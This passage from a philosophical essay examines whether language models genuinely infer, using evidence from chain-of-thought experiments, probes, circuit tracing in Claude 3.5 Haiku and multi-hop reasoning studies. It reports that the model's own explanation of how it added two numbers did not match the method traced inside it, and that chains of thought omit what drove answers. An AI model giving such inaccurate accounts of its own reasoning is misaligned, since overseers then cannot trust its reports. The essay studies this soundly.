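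Omissions matter more on the view that a thinker must be able to become aware of why she draws her conclusion. A model that could never report what led to its answer would fail that requirement. But the experiments measure only what models mention, which may be less than they could mention if asked. Boppana and colleagues point out that developers train reasoning models mainly to reach correct answers, so training does little to make their chains of thought informative about how they reached those answers.

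### From dependence to taking

The experiments that change what a chain says provide some evidence for one half of the taking condition, that a thinker draws the conclusion because she takes the premises to support it. On hard problems, the answer often depends on what the model has written, so the model is not like the detective who had made up his mind beforehand. But Boghossian requires the answer to depend on a view about what the premises support, and none of the experiments isolates such a view.

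A thought can also depend on an earlier one without the thinker taking the earlier one to support it. The depressive's thought about the suffering in the world would disappear if he stopped thinking that he is having fun. The Huhulian example shows more than this kind of dependence, because when the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model's result changed to 6%, which is what the new figures support. But a pocket calculator would also have given a new result, without taking the figures to support it. A written warrant would not settle whether the model takes its premises to support its answer either, as the Tortoise's challenge showed.

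A better experiment would keep the premises the same and change whether they support the conclusion. After the model has written that it rained, the researchers could add that the city has covered its streets with a roof. The rain is as certain as before, but it no longer gives much reason to think that the streets are wet. If a model withdrew its conclusion in many unfamiliar cases like this one, and did so because of the added sentence, it would be sensitive to support and not only to the presence of certain premises. Smithies and Wright could accept this as a sign of inference without supposing that the model takes its premises to support its conclusion. Boghossian would still want to know whether the sensitivity comes from a state that represents the support, which can't be established by adding more sentences to the chain.

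Most of these results come from models that outsiders can open and alter. The newest include Gemma 4, whose activations Scalena and colleagues read with a probe, and Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model that Brauer and colleagues tested only for whether filler improved its accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which are closed, appear only in Greenblatt's filler tests, which measured accuracy and not what happened inside the models. None of these is among the leading models of October 2026. Lanham and colleagues and Boppana and colleagues both found that larger models depended less on their chains of thought for questions of the same difficulty. Today's strongest models may therefore reach many more answers before they write anything, and any inference behind such an answer would have to take place in the activations.

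## Do the steps inside a model amount to inference?

Someone who knows that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin can infer that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. A language model can give the same answer in a single forward pass, without writing any steps. It may first identify the state as Texas and use that to find the capital, or it may rely on a direct association between "Dallas" and "Austin", formed because the two words often appeared near each other in its training data. The answer is the same either way, so researchers have to examine the activations to find out which happened.

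### Reading and altering activations

Friedman and Duede explain how researchers train a probe, a tool for examining activations, to detect truth. The researchers give the model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" and record the activations in one layer. The probe receives only these numbers and a label for each sentence, "true" or "false". If it then labels new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about which sentences are true.

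But a model may not use all the information in its activations. The rust on a car carries information about the car's age, but no part of the car uses it. An activation therefore represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the model uses that information. A probe shows only that the information is there. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes to match. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to match the verb to "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects, so it had been using that information.

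Circuit tracing follows several such steps in a row. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a network often responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated or suppressed which others. Because the trace describes the substitute, they checked it by altering the corresponding activations in Claude itself. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes, so the examples can show that a kind of step occurs in a model but not how often.

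### From Dallas to Austin

The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated others that make the model name a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together led to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed one group of features at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. Finally, they replaced the middle step by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

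The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" can't explain the answer "Sacramento". A person who mistakenly thought that Dallas was in California would reach the same conclusion. The activations for Texas therefore pass both tests, since they carry information about the state and the model uses that information to find the capital.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that works alongside the step through Texas. This poses a problem for Wright's Simple Proposal, which requires a thinker's reason to completely explain why she accepts the conclusion, but the proposal seems too strict here. A woman who grew up in Dallas may think of "Austin" partly because she has often heard the two names together. She can still infer that it is the capital of her state from what she knows about Texas.

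It is less clear what the model's premises are. Chalmers points out that an active concept is not a proposition. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" or in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Similarly, active features for Dallas and Texas don't by themselves amount to the thought that Dallas is in Texas. The replacement experiment provides some evidence for that thought, because the model treats the state as the one whose capital it has to name. But this only shows how the model uses "Texas" in one sentence, and a belief that Dallas is in Texas should also be usable in many other contexts.

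In a medical example, the prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has pain in her upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests. The model had to say what other symptom a doctor should ask about, and it chose visual disturbances. The trace contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect vision, although the prompt never mentions it. The pregnancy and the blood pressure contributed most to activating these features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem, a diagnosis it had originally represented more weakly than pre-eclampsia.

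This resembles a doctor's inference from evidence that makes a diagnosis likely but doesn't prove it. In a less convincing example, the model suggested asking a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain. The trace contained features for a serious heart condition that causes such pain, but the man's symptoms contributed only weakly to them. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was weighing the possible diagnoses. A model can suggest a sensible question even when little inside it looks like support for that question.

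### How a model adds two numbers

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, writing that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths.

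They attribute the gap to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add in some other way. The gap matters mainly on the view that a thinker must be able to become aware of why she draws her conclusion.

We could describe the two paths as an inference from "the sum is near 92" and "the sum ends in 5" to "the sum is 95". But one path may just make numbers near 92 more probable, and the other may make numbers that end in 5 more probable, so that 95 is the most probable overall. If one friend votes for a restaurant because it is close and another because it is cheap, they end up somewhere close and cheap, but neither has inferred that it is both.

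Other results make the addition look more like reasoning. The same feature for 6 and 9 is active when the model completes a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 and 9, the model changed the year to 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to output "9", but they also activate other features that use the 9 to reach 27. The model has to work out that it should add, which numbers to add, and whether the sum is the final answer.

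### How general are such steps?

The step from Texas to Austin depends on a fact that isn't in the prompt. Chalmers suggests that a network's active attitudes would be in its activations and its standing attitudes in its weights. The weights may therefore hold a standing belief that Austin is the capital of Texas. Or they may just take the model from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin", as wiring could take a creature from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem.

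One way to distinguish these is to change the fact. If the model has a standing belief that Austin is the capital, replacing that belief should also change other answers that depend on it. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which researchers edited a single fact in a model and the change did not spread to facts that depended on it. This counts against a standing belief, though perhaps the editing methods were too crude to change one.

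Yang and colleagues tested models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The first step is to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder. To test it, they checked whether a layer's activations favoured the name "Stevie" more after this description than after "the singer of 'Thriller'". This happened in about 70% of cases. To test the second step, from Wonder to his mother, they made the activations favour "Stevie" more strongly and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The results varied widely by type of question, and for up to 23% of types both effects occurred more than 80% of the time. Larger models were better at the first step but not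 at the second.

A model can answer such questions correctly without combining two facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name and "United States" may have appeared in the same training texts, so the researchers left out pairs of names that might have occurred together. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a stricter test that trained models such as GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. They can't have memorised those answers, because the invented fact was new. So models can take two genuine steps in one pass, but learning two facts separately doesn't guarantee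 that they can combine them.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation from a much smaller network. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on facts about invented things. It learned every fact separately, but its training included two-step questions about only some of them. In the table, "practised" facts are the ones the researchers used to build those questions.

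| First fact | Second fact | Result on new two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improved later in training |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance |

By the fifth layer, the network had represented the entity that links the two facts (the counterpart of Texas). Zhang and colleagues replaced this representation with one of the same entity produced by a different fact. Late in training, the network usually still answered correctly, so it had a single representation of the entity that any fact could lead to. The problem was in the upper layers. When the network answers a question about a single fact, it already has the answer by the fifth layer, and the upper layers only have to turn it into output. They therefore never learn to start from the linking entity and find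 a fact about it that they weren't trained to retrieve.

### What one pass cannot do

Zhang and colleagues could remove this failure by running the same layers twice, so that the second step used the layers that had learned the facts. Writing down the intermediate result should help for a similar reason. If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas", the word "Texas" enters at the first layer on the next pass, leaving an ordinary question about the capital of Texas.

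The fixed number of layers also imposes a mathematical limit, because larger problems may require more steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that has limited numerical precision and answers immediately can solve only problems that a shallow parallel circuit can solve. Computer scientists widely believe that this excludes many problems that an ordinary computer solves easily. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a transformer can solve more problems if it may first write intermediate steps, and still more as the number of allowed steps grows. The proofs concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, not what training will produce.

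Any long inference that a model makes must therefore run partly through its text. This complicates the claim in the title of *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*. Wang compares three explanations of why models do better on multi-step problems when they can write first: the content of the text, the internal states, or just the extra computation. He thinks the evidence favours internal states, because a result can be detectable in them before it appears in the text, and altering them can change how well a model reasons. But he offers this as a default and allows that the text can matter more when a task forces the model to rely on written steps. A model can also use its text and internal states together, as a mathematician uses her notes and her understanding in a long proof.

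### Transitions driven by content

On Kornblith's account, a system reasons if its belief-like states interact on the basis of what they represent. If we grant that models have such states, the model in the Dallas experiment meets this condition. When researchers replaced its representation of Texas with one of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced the state for "spider" with the one for "ant".

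But the depressive's association satisfies Kornblith's account too. The replacement experiments don't show whether the model is also sensitive to evidence, as the plover seems to be, because the researchers change what the model represents without giving it any evidence.

### Rules and the things they apply to

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also require sentence-like states and a built-in rule that applies to their structure, whatever they are about. To follow such a rule, a system has to keep track of what fills each place in it, which cognitive scientists call variable binding. Millière and Buckner illustrate the difference that order makes with "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry". A system in which features for Jerry, Paul and love are merely active at the same time can't tell these thoughts apart.

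Models do some binding. In a phrase like "the keys to the cabinet are", they match "are" to "keys" and not to "cabinet", so they keep track of which noun is the subject. Wang also cites probes that recover the situation a text describes from a model's activations, even when the model's answer about it is wrong. Recovering a whole situation includes recovering which property belongs to which thing. And in the network that Zhang and colleagues trained, a representation of the linking thing worked equally well whichever fact it came from. A rule that applies to anything of the right kind would require this.

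But the steps also depend on subject matter in ways that such a rule should not. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with something other than an American state, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that these features fit the mechanism less naturally. A rule for finding the capital of any place should work equally well for every place. The memorised sums have a similar limit. The feature for 6 and 9 works for astronomy as well as for journals, but the model has a different feature for 9 and 9, so it seems to be looking up sums in a table rather than applying a rule for all digits.

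Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a more basic weakness. He gave models a short prompt in which three sentences stated people's birth years and three more stated that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people. To answer the question that followed, a model had to combine two of the sentences, keeping track of who went with whom and with which year. It needed no outside knowledge. Guessing would score 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. Models of other designs did no better than guessing. The same transformers scored over 60% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

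The network that Zhang and colleagues trained failed whenever the second fact was unpractised, because its upper layers had never learned to use such facts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can reply that a mind may have a rule that it seldom follows. That would be a good defence if the failures were scattered, but this pattern looks like the absence of a general rule rather than interference with one.

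The evidence comes mostly from small networks and from models that had only been pretrained. Allen-Zhu thinks developers should include examples of simple reasoning early in pretraining, which suggests that the weakness is partly due to what the models had practised. Today's leading models have had much more practice and may have learned steps that apply to any subject. The experiments so far support the more limited claim that models can make transitions that cover many subjects and depend on some structure. Such transitions would satisfy Kornblith, but not yet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum.

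### Detecting correct answers

A state could be a taking only if it was related to whether the premises support the conclusion. Wang cites research in which probes used a reasoning model's activations to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct, sometimes before the model had finished writing it. The researchers could shorten the chain of thought with little or no loss of accuracy by stopping the model when a probe predicted that the answer was correct.

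One reason to doubt that this is a view about the model's own reasoning is that an answer can be correct without being supported by the reasoning that led to it. A perfect detector of correct answers would accept Fermat's Last Theorem from a student who leapt to it from the axioms of arithmetic, because the theorem is true. It would also reject a good inference from a false premise, such as the inference someone makes from the premise that it rained when she only dreamt it. To find out what the probe detects, researchers would have to test it on good arguments for false conclusions and bad arguments for true ones. Without that test, the probe may only be tracking how plausible an answer is, as the feeling of rightness that Melis describes tends to do.

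The other reason is that the researchers used the information to stop the model, but the model itself may not have used it. The result shows that the activations carry information about correctness, which meets only one of the two tests for a representation.

Lindsey and colleagues describe features that do affect whether a model answers. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. When the prompt was not formatted as a conversation, the same model completed the sentence with "Pickleball". In the conversation, "can't answer" features were active and outweighed others that push the model to name a sport. The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default when a user asks something, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. The researchers suggest that features for familiar people and subjects normally suppress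 them.

A state that makes the model hold back from answering is close to what Buckner and Melis require, since both want a thinker to be able to stop when it has too little evidence. But these features respond to whether the name is familiar, not to whether anything supports the answer, and someone who knows a great deal about an athlete can still draw a bad conclusion about him.

### An experiment on taking

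To look for a taking, researchers could compare prompts that are built from the same sentences but differ in what supports what. One prompt contains "if it rained, the streets are wet", and another contains "if the streets are wet, it rained". Both also state that it rained, but only the first prompt's premises support the conclusion that the streets are wet, by modus ponens. The researchers would need many such pairs, including some about invented things, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting which conclusions are plausible. They would also have to test the probe on other forms of argument, because one that worked only for modus ponens might have learned to recognise word order.

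If the probe succeeded, researchers could go back to the first prompt and weaken the state the probe had found without changing the premises. The table shows how the model should then answer, depending on what the state represents.

| Question to the model | That the premises support the conclusion | That it rained | That if it rained the streets are wet | That the streets are wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
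| Did it rain? | Yes | Unsure | Yes | Yes |
| If it rained, are the streets wet? | Yes | Yes | Unsure | Yes |
| Are the streets wet? | Unsure | Unsure | Unsure | Unsure |
| A burst pipe has flooded the streets. Are they wet now? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unsure |

A model that gave the answers in the column for support would resemble Carroll's Tortoise, who accepts A, B and the conditional C but not Z. The researchers should also ask about an unrelated argument, to check that they haven't only lowered the model's confidence in general. They should then try the reverse, strengthening the state in the prompt where the premises don't support the conclusion. If the model then concluded that the streets were wet, the state would be producing the conclusion, as Boghossian's "because" requires. Changing activations adds no text, so the result couldn't come from additional computation, a possibility that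 is one of Wang's complaints about earlier experiments.

Wright could still deny that the state is a taking. Disabling a part of any mechanism that leads from premises to a conclusion will stop the conclusion, whether or not that part represents anything. It could help to have the model judge whether someone else's argument from the same premises is a good one. If the state that governs the model's own conclusions also governs its judgments of other people's arguments, it is more plausible that the state represents support. If it affects only the model's own next step, Wright's description is better.

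Hlobil would interpret the result differently, because he identifies the taking with the inferring. On his account, the researchers would have prevented an inference rather than removed one of its causes. If a model could tell good arguments from bad ones on any subject, but a thorough search found no separate state for support, this would be some evidence that it infers without taking its premises to support its conclusions. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, since the state might be spread across the network in a way that the probe can't detect.

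### Why behaviour still matters

Friedman and Duede doubt that internal methods can settle questions of this kind unless researchers also study what models do in a variety of situations. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, although she wouldn't bet her own money on it. Like belief, acceptance can guide action, cover many subjects and be fairly consistent. But it changes with what is at stake, while belief should change only with the evidence. A probe trained on a list of statements can't tell the two apart. It may also detect something that usually goes with truth, such as what most experts believe.

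The same problem would affect a probe for support. In a logic puzzle, a model might treat the premises as supporting the conclusion because the puzzle seems to call for it. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment in ordinary conversation and in tasks where the model acts on its conclusion. They could then vary the stakes and the evidence separately, since a state that represents support should respond only to the evidence.

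Friedman and Duede use an example from neuroscience to show how behaviour can guide the search for internal mechanisms. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Scientists studied their responses by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that such broad signals are mostly communication, and that prey produces narrow ones. When they used narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

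The objection is a good reason to combine the two kinds of evidence, and Friedman and Duede accept that work on internal mechanisms is worth pursuing. But behavioural evidence can't replace that work, because a model that uses Texas as an intermediate step and a model that relies on a shortcut would both answer "Austin". Only the replacement experiment showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the intermediate step.

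Behaviour is also evidence of whether such a step is the model's own or only the work of some part of it, a distinction that Gottlieb and colleagues stress. One sign that the step is the model's own is that it changes with new information. The illusory bump looks the same whatever the person learns about the light. Suppose a user tells a model that Texas has moved its capital to Houston and then asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If the model answers "Houston" without writing anything first, the step reflects what the user said. If it still answers "Austin", although it accepts that the capital has moved, the step is more like the bump.

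## Are a language model's transitions only associations?

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if a language model thinks at all, it only associates thoughts, like the depressive who thinks of the world's suffering when he is having fun. A model that switches from "Austin" to "Houston" when a user says that Texas has moved its capital seems to be responding to a reason, but they think this is an illusion. They developed this view in reply to an argument that language models don't think.

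### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that thinkers are by nature rational and that ChatGPT would not be. Gottlieb and colleagues state the argument like this:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

The premises don't contradict each other. Together they imply that a thinking model would be both rational and not rational, which is impossible.

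In this argument, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the premises entail the conclusion or make it more probable. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang accept the second premise because they think a model's evidence is always about words. For example, a model might have evidence that "wet" often comes after "it rained, so the streets are". That isn't evidence about actual streets, so a model that drew a conclusion about streets from it would be confusing words with things.

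To support the first premise, Stoljar and Zhang ask us to imagine a creature that never responds correctly to its evidence. They think it's better to say this creature isn't a thinker than to call it an extremely irrational one. They allow that real thinkers often make mistakes.

The second premise doesn't fit the supposition that models may have belief-like states about the world. If a model has something like the belief that it rained, its evidence is about rain and can support a conclusion about streets. Stoljar and Zhang concede that a model's conclusions might also be about words, in which case its inferences could be correct. They think this matters little, since the model would be right only about tokens. But the model would then be rational by their definition, which would make the second premise false.

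In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein gives another reason to doubt that models are rational. He argues that the probabilities a next-word predictor gives for events in the world must be incoherent, so it would accept some set of bets that guarantees it a loss. This doesn't support the second premise much, because people who judge "A and B" more probable than "A" are also incoherent, but they still think.

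### Bad inferences are still inferences

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. They argue that an irrational model would be a thinker, because anyone who is irrational makes incorrect inferences, and anyone who makes inferences, even incorrect ones, thinks.

An incorrect inference is still an inference, even though some adjectives cancel the noun they describe (a fake diamond isn't a diamond). A mathematics teacher who marks a student's inference wrong doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that rival accounts of inference agree on this. On Boghossian's account, someone who wrongly takes her premises to support her conclusion has still taken them to support it, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees the stick. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a mind could have a bad rule built into it, such as one that leads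 from "if p then q" and "q" to "p". On Buckner's account, if a lioness that has learned to attack giraffes stuck in deep sand misjudges the sand after a storm and gets kicked, she has still made an inference, though a bad one.

This is right about single inferences, but Stoljar and Zhang's creature gets everything wrong. A chess player can make an illegal move, but someone who makes only illegal moves isn't playing chess. Wright similarly says that we couldn't attribute desires and beliefs to someone who consistently failed to act on them. So Gottlieb and colleagues have shown that a thinker can be irrational at times, but not that one could be irrational all the time.

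### Changing a model by training

A rock is neither rational nor irrational, because it makes no inferences. Gottlieb and colleagues call such things arational and suggest that a mind could be arational too, if its thoughts only triggered one another by association. They don't conclude that language models are arational just because the models are networks of connections. Such a network could also carry out rules, so Gottlieb and colleagues need a test for what kind of transition a model makes.

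They adapt Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's test, which is what it takes to stop a transition. Suppose someone vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish. The smell will then make her feel sick, even if she learns that somebody had poisoned the fish and that lutefisk itself is harmless. There are two ways to change such a link. In extinction, the learner repeatedly meets one thing without the other, as when a dog that salivates at the sound of a bell hears it many times without getting food. In counterconditioning, the learner comes to connect something with an opposite value, as when a shock collar makes a dog dislike leaving the yard. Gottlieb and colleagues argue:

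1. If only extinction or counterconditioning, and not reasons, can directly change a transition between thoughts, the transition is probably associative.
2. Only extinction or counterconditioning, and not reasons, can directly change a language model's transitions.
3. So a language model's transitions are probably associative.

The word "directly" rules out interventions such as removing part of someone's brain, which would disrupt both inferences and associations. Gottlieb and colleagues defend the second premise by considering four ways to change a model: further pretraining, fine-tuning, adjusting its settings and chatting with it.

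They classify further pretraining as extinction. A model trained only on Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will always continue "sleep" with "furiously". If developers then train it on all of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, the link will weaken until the model writes something like "peacefully" instead.

In their view, fine-tuning is counterconditioning. A model trained on internet forums may answer users with "that's a stupid question". If human raters give this reply low scores, the training algorithm makes it less probable. The low score works like the shock from the collar, though the model need not feel anything.

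One of the settings is temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. If zᵢ is the score that the model computes for token i, and T is the temperature, the probability of picking that token is:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

When T is close to zero, the model is almost certain to choose the token with the highest score. When T is higher, other tokens become more likely, so a model that always answered "Where is Paris?" with "France" may sometimes write "France, which is in Europe". Gottlieb and colleagues say that T affects the model's output without acting on any particular transition. They compare it to electrodes that make you think of food whenever you try to solve an equation, which would reveal nothing about how you thought before.

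Gottlieb and colleagues' argument from training might seem to apply to people too, because people also learn from repetition and reward. A teenager may stop calling questions stupid because others frown at him, and a pupil learns long division partly from the marks she gets, but nobody concludes that her divisions are only associations. Gottlieb and colleagues can answer that people, unlike models, also respond to reasons. But then how developers train a model is, by itself, little evidence that its transitions are only associations, and the argument depends on whether chatting can give a model a reason.

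Some training also doesn't look like conditioning. In the experiments on invented facts, models such as GPT-4o could sometimes combine a new fact with a real one they already had, and so give answers that nobody had trained them to connect with the questions. Extinction and counterconditioning probably wouldn't do this, since they only weaken a link or give it a new value.

### Changing a model by talking to it

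Suppose a prompt states that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and asks what goes with 4. A model can answer 9, as though it had worked out that y = 2x + 1. Researchers call this in-context learning. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that it seems to be real learning and that it doesn't look much like associative learning. But they deny that the model is responding to reasons.

Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish a reason that exists for doing something from the reason for which someone does it. The health benefits of vegetables are a reason to eat them, but a person may eat them only to please her parents. If a user writes that Baltimore isn't in Texas, there is a reason for the model to stop treating Baltimore as the capital of Texas. For this to be the reason for which the model stops, the model would have to believe what the user wrote. Gottlieb and colleagues think that a model's beliefs,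 if it has any, depend on its weights. Since the weights stay the same during a conversation, they conclude that a model can't acquire a belief by chatting. Some philosophers say that a person's reason is her belief, and others that it is the proposition she believes or the fact that makes it true. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because on each view she must believe the proposition.

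The weak point in Gottlieb and colleagues' argument is their claim about weights. They cite Chalmers, but he places only standing attitudes in the weights and suggests that active ones are in the activations. They themselves count a person's current judgments as thoughts, along with her standing beliefs. Suppose the woman who remembers the rain hears that the city has covered its streets with a roof, so she stops expecting them to be wet. What she has just heard is her reason, even if she forgets it a minute later. Similarly, a model's state could last for only one conversation and still be its reason for what it writes in that conversation.

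Such a state can last beyond a single token. Attention lets the model draw on what it computed for earlier sentences, so the remark about Baltimore can still affect an answer ten paragraphs later. If the model has a belief about Baltimore, it is more likely to be in the activations than in the text of the conversation. A note on a fridge isn't a belief, and a conversation can contain claims that the model rejects. Whether the model accepts a claim depends on how it processes the text.

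Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that the user's message changes only the input. The link between Texas and Austin remains in the weights and will produce "Austin" again in the next conversation. But people's inferences also depend on something that new information doesn't change. When the woman hears about the roof, she stops believing that if it rained, the streets are wet, but she can still reason by modus ponens. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a thinker's beliefs can't alter the rules built into her mind. We would therefore expect fixed weights operating on changing activations whether a model infers or associates.

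The word "only" in Gottlieb and colleagues' second premise is also a problem. They say that chatting doesn't seem to be extinction or counterconditioning. If chatting directly changes a model's transitions, the premise is false, whether or not the change is rational. To keep the premise, they must deny that chatting changes the transitions at all, and their reason is again that the weights don't change.

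They also consider a less demanding kind of response to reasons, in which a user's message only directs the model's attention. Attention can be irrational, as when an employer who is prejudiced against some applicants looks only for flaws in their CVs. But they follow Siegel in holding that we can assess attention as rational or irrational only when an inference controls it. So we would have to know whether models infer before we could say whether their attention is rational. This is a fair objection to using attention as evidence of inference. But it doesn't show that the model's attention isn't rational, so it doesn't support the claim that reasons can't change a model.

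In-context learning is better evidence that a model's transitions are more than associations than that they involve reasons. *Talking About Large Language Models* describes in-context learning as pattern completion. If the prompt contains "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", a model will probably continue "crick, crack ->" with "cruck". The model is unlikely to have stored a link between these words, since several of them are nonsense. It needs a procedure that works whatever letters surround the vowel, which is more like following a rule.

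But a spreadsheet can also fit a line to three points without treating them as evidence. Suppose the prompt states that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 70, then explains that 70 is a misprint for 7. A program that only fits a curve to the numbers will still fit the 70. If a model ignores the 70 because of the explanation, and does the same in many unfamiliar cases, it is responding to how good the evidence is. The association between the smell of lutefisk and nausea, by contrast, persists however good the evidence is that the dish was harmless.

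### Likely words and logical steps

Other sceptics base their case on what a language model computes. According to *Talking About Large Language Models*, someone who gives a model the words "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing, and not asking it to make a deduction. On this view, when the model reasons correctly over several steps, it does so by imitating well-formed arguments in its training data or its prompt.

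The paper does, however, call the question of whether systems based on language models can reason "harder to settle" than whether they have beliefs, because logic works the same way whatever the premises are about. It contrasts models with theorem provers, programs whose computations have the same structure as the proofs they produce, but allows that researchers might one day find a mechanism of this kind inside a model. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) notes that readers have more than once mistaken his earlier paper for a reductionist one. He thinks talk of belief becomes more appropriate as systems built on language models become more sophisticated.

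Højer makes the statistical claim more precise. He treats a language model as a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state and not on how the process reached it. For a language model, the current state is the text in its context window. He then defines what it would be for a model to conform to a rule such as modus ponens. Let κ(y | x) be the probability that the model continues text x with y. The model conforms to the rule if, for every x and y such that y follows from x by the rule:

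κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is a small number that measures how imperfect the model's "reasoning" is. The inequality must also hold when someone rewords x without changing its logic. Højer thinks that nothing guarantees a model will meet this condition, and that even a very small δ would show only that its probabilities are stable.

But a Markov process can follow logical rules. A theorem prover's next step also depends only on its current state, which includes the lines it has already proved. The lack of a guarantee doesn't settle whether a model reasons either, because people have no guarantee against fallacies. Højer starts from definitions of reasoning as logical and systematic thinking, but on Boghossian's account, the gambler who expects tails after five heads is inferring even though his thinking isn't logical. Højer's measure could still be useful, because a model that kept δ small for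 invented subjects as well as familiar ones would be less likely to depend on links between particular words.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models only appear to perform abduction, or inference from an effect to a likely cause. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn, for example, may infer that it rained, though a sprinkler could also explain it. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes that Alice found Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. The model suggests that Bob slipped on the coffee, or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and it calls the slip plausible. On their view, the model has reproduced the form of an explanation from the many explanations that people have written. Given a mention of smoke, a model predicts the word "fire" without inferring that there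 is a fire, as a person who saw smoke would.

Floridi and colleagues concede that a model can also name fire as a possible cause when someone asks about smoke, because it has learned the causal relation "as a linguistic association". This makes it hard to say what evidence would count against their view. They suggest that models that do well on reasoning tests learned suitable patterns in training, and they take failures on altered versions of a problem as a sign that models don't reason. Many of the failures they describe are from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have replaced.

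Evidence from inside a model could help decide the matter. In the medical example from circuit tracing, the model's question about the patient's vision depended on an internal state for pre-eclampsia. The model was using a possible explanation of the symptoms as well as reproducing the form of one, though this doesn't prove that it was making an abductive inference. Floridi and colleagues also hold that a model can't withhold an explanation, even when it has no basis for one. Yet the same model declined to name Michael Batkin's sport, although it seems to have done so because the name was unfamiliar.

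### Why predicting text may require inference

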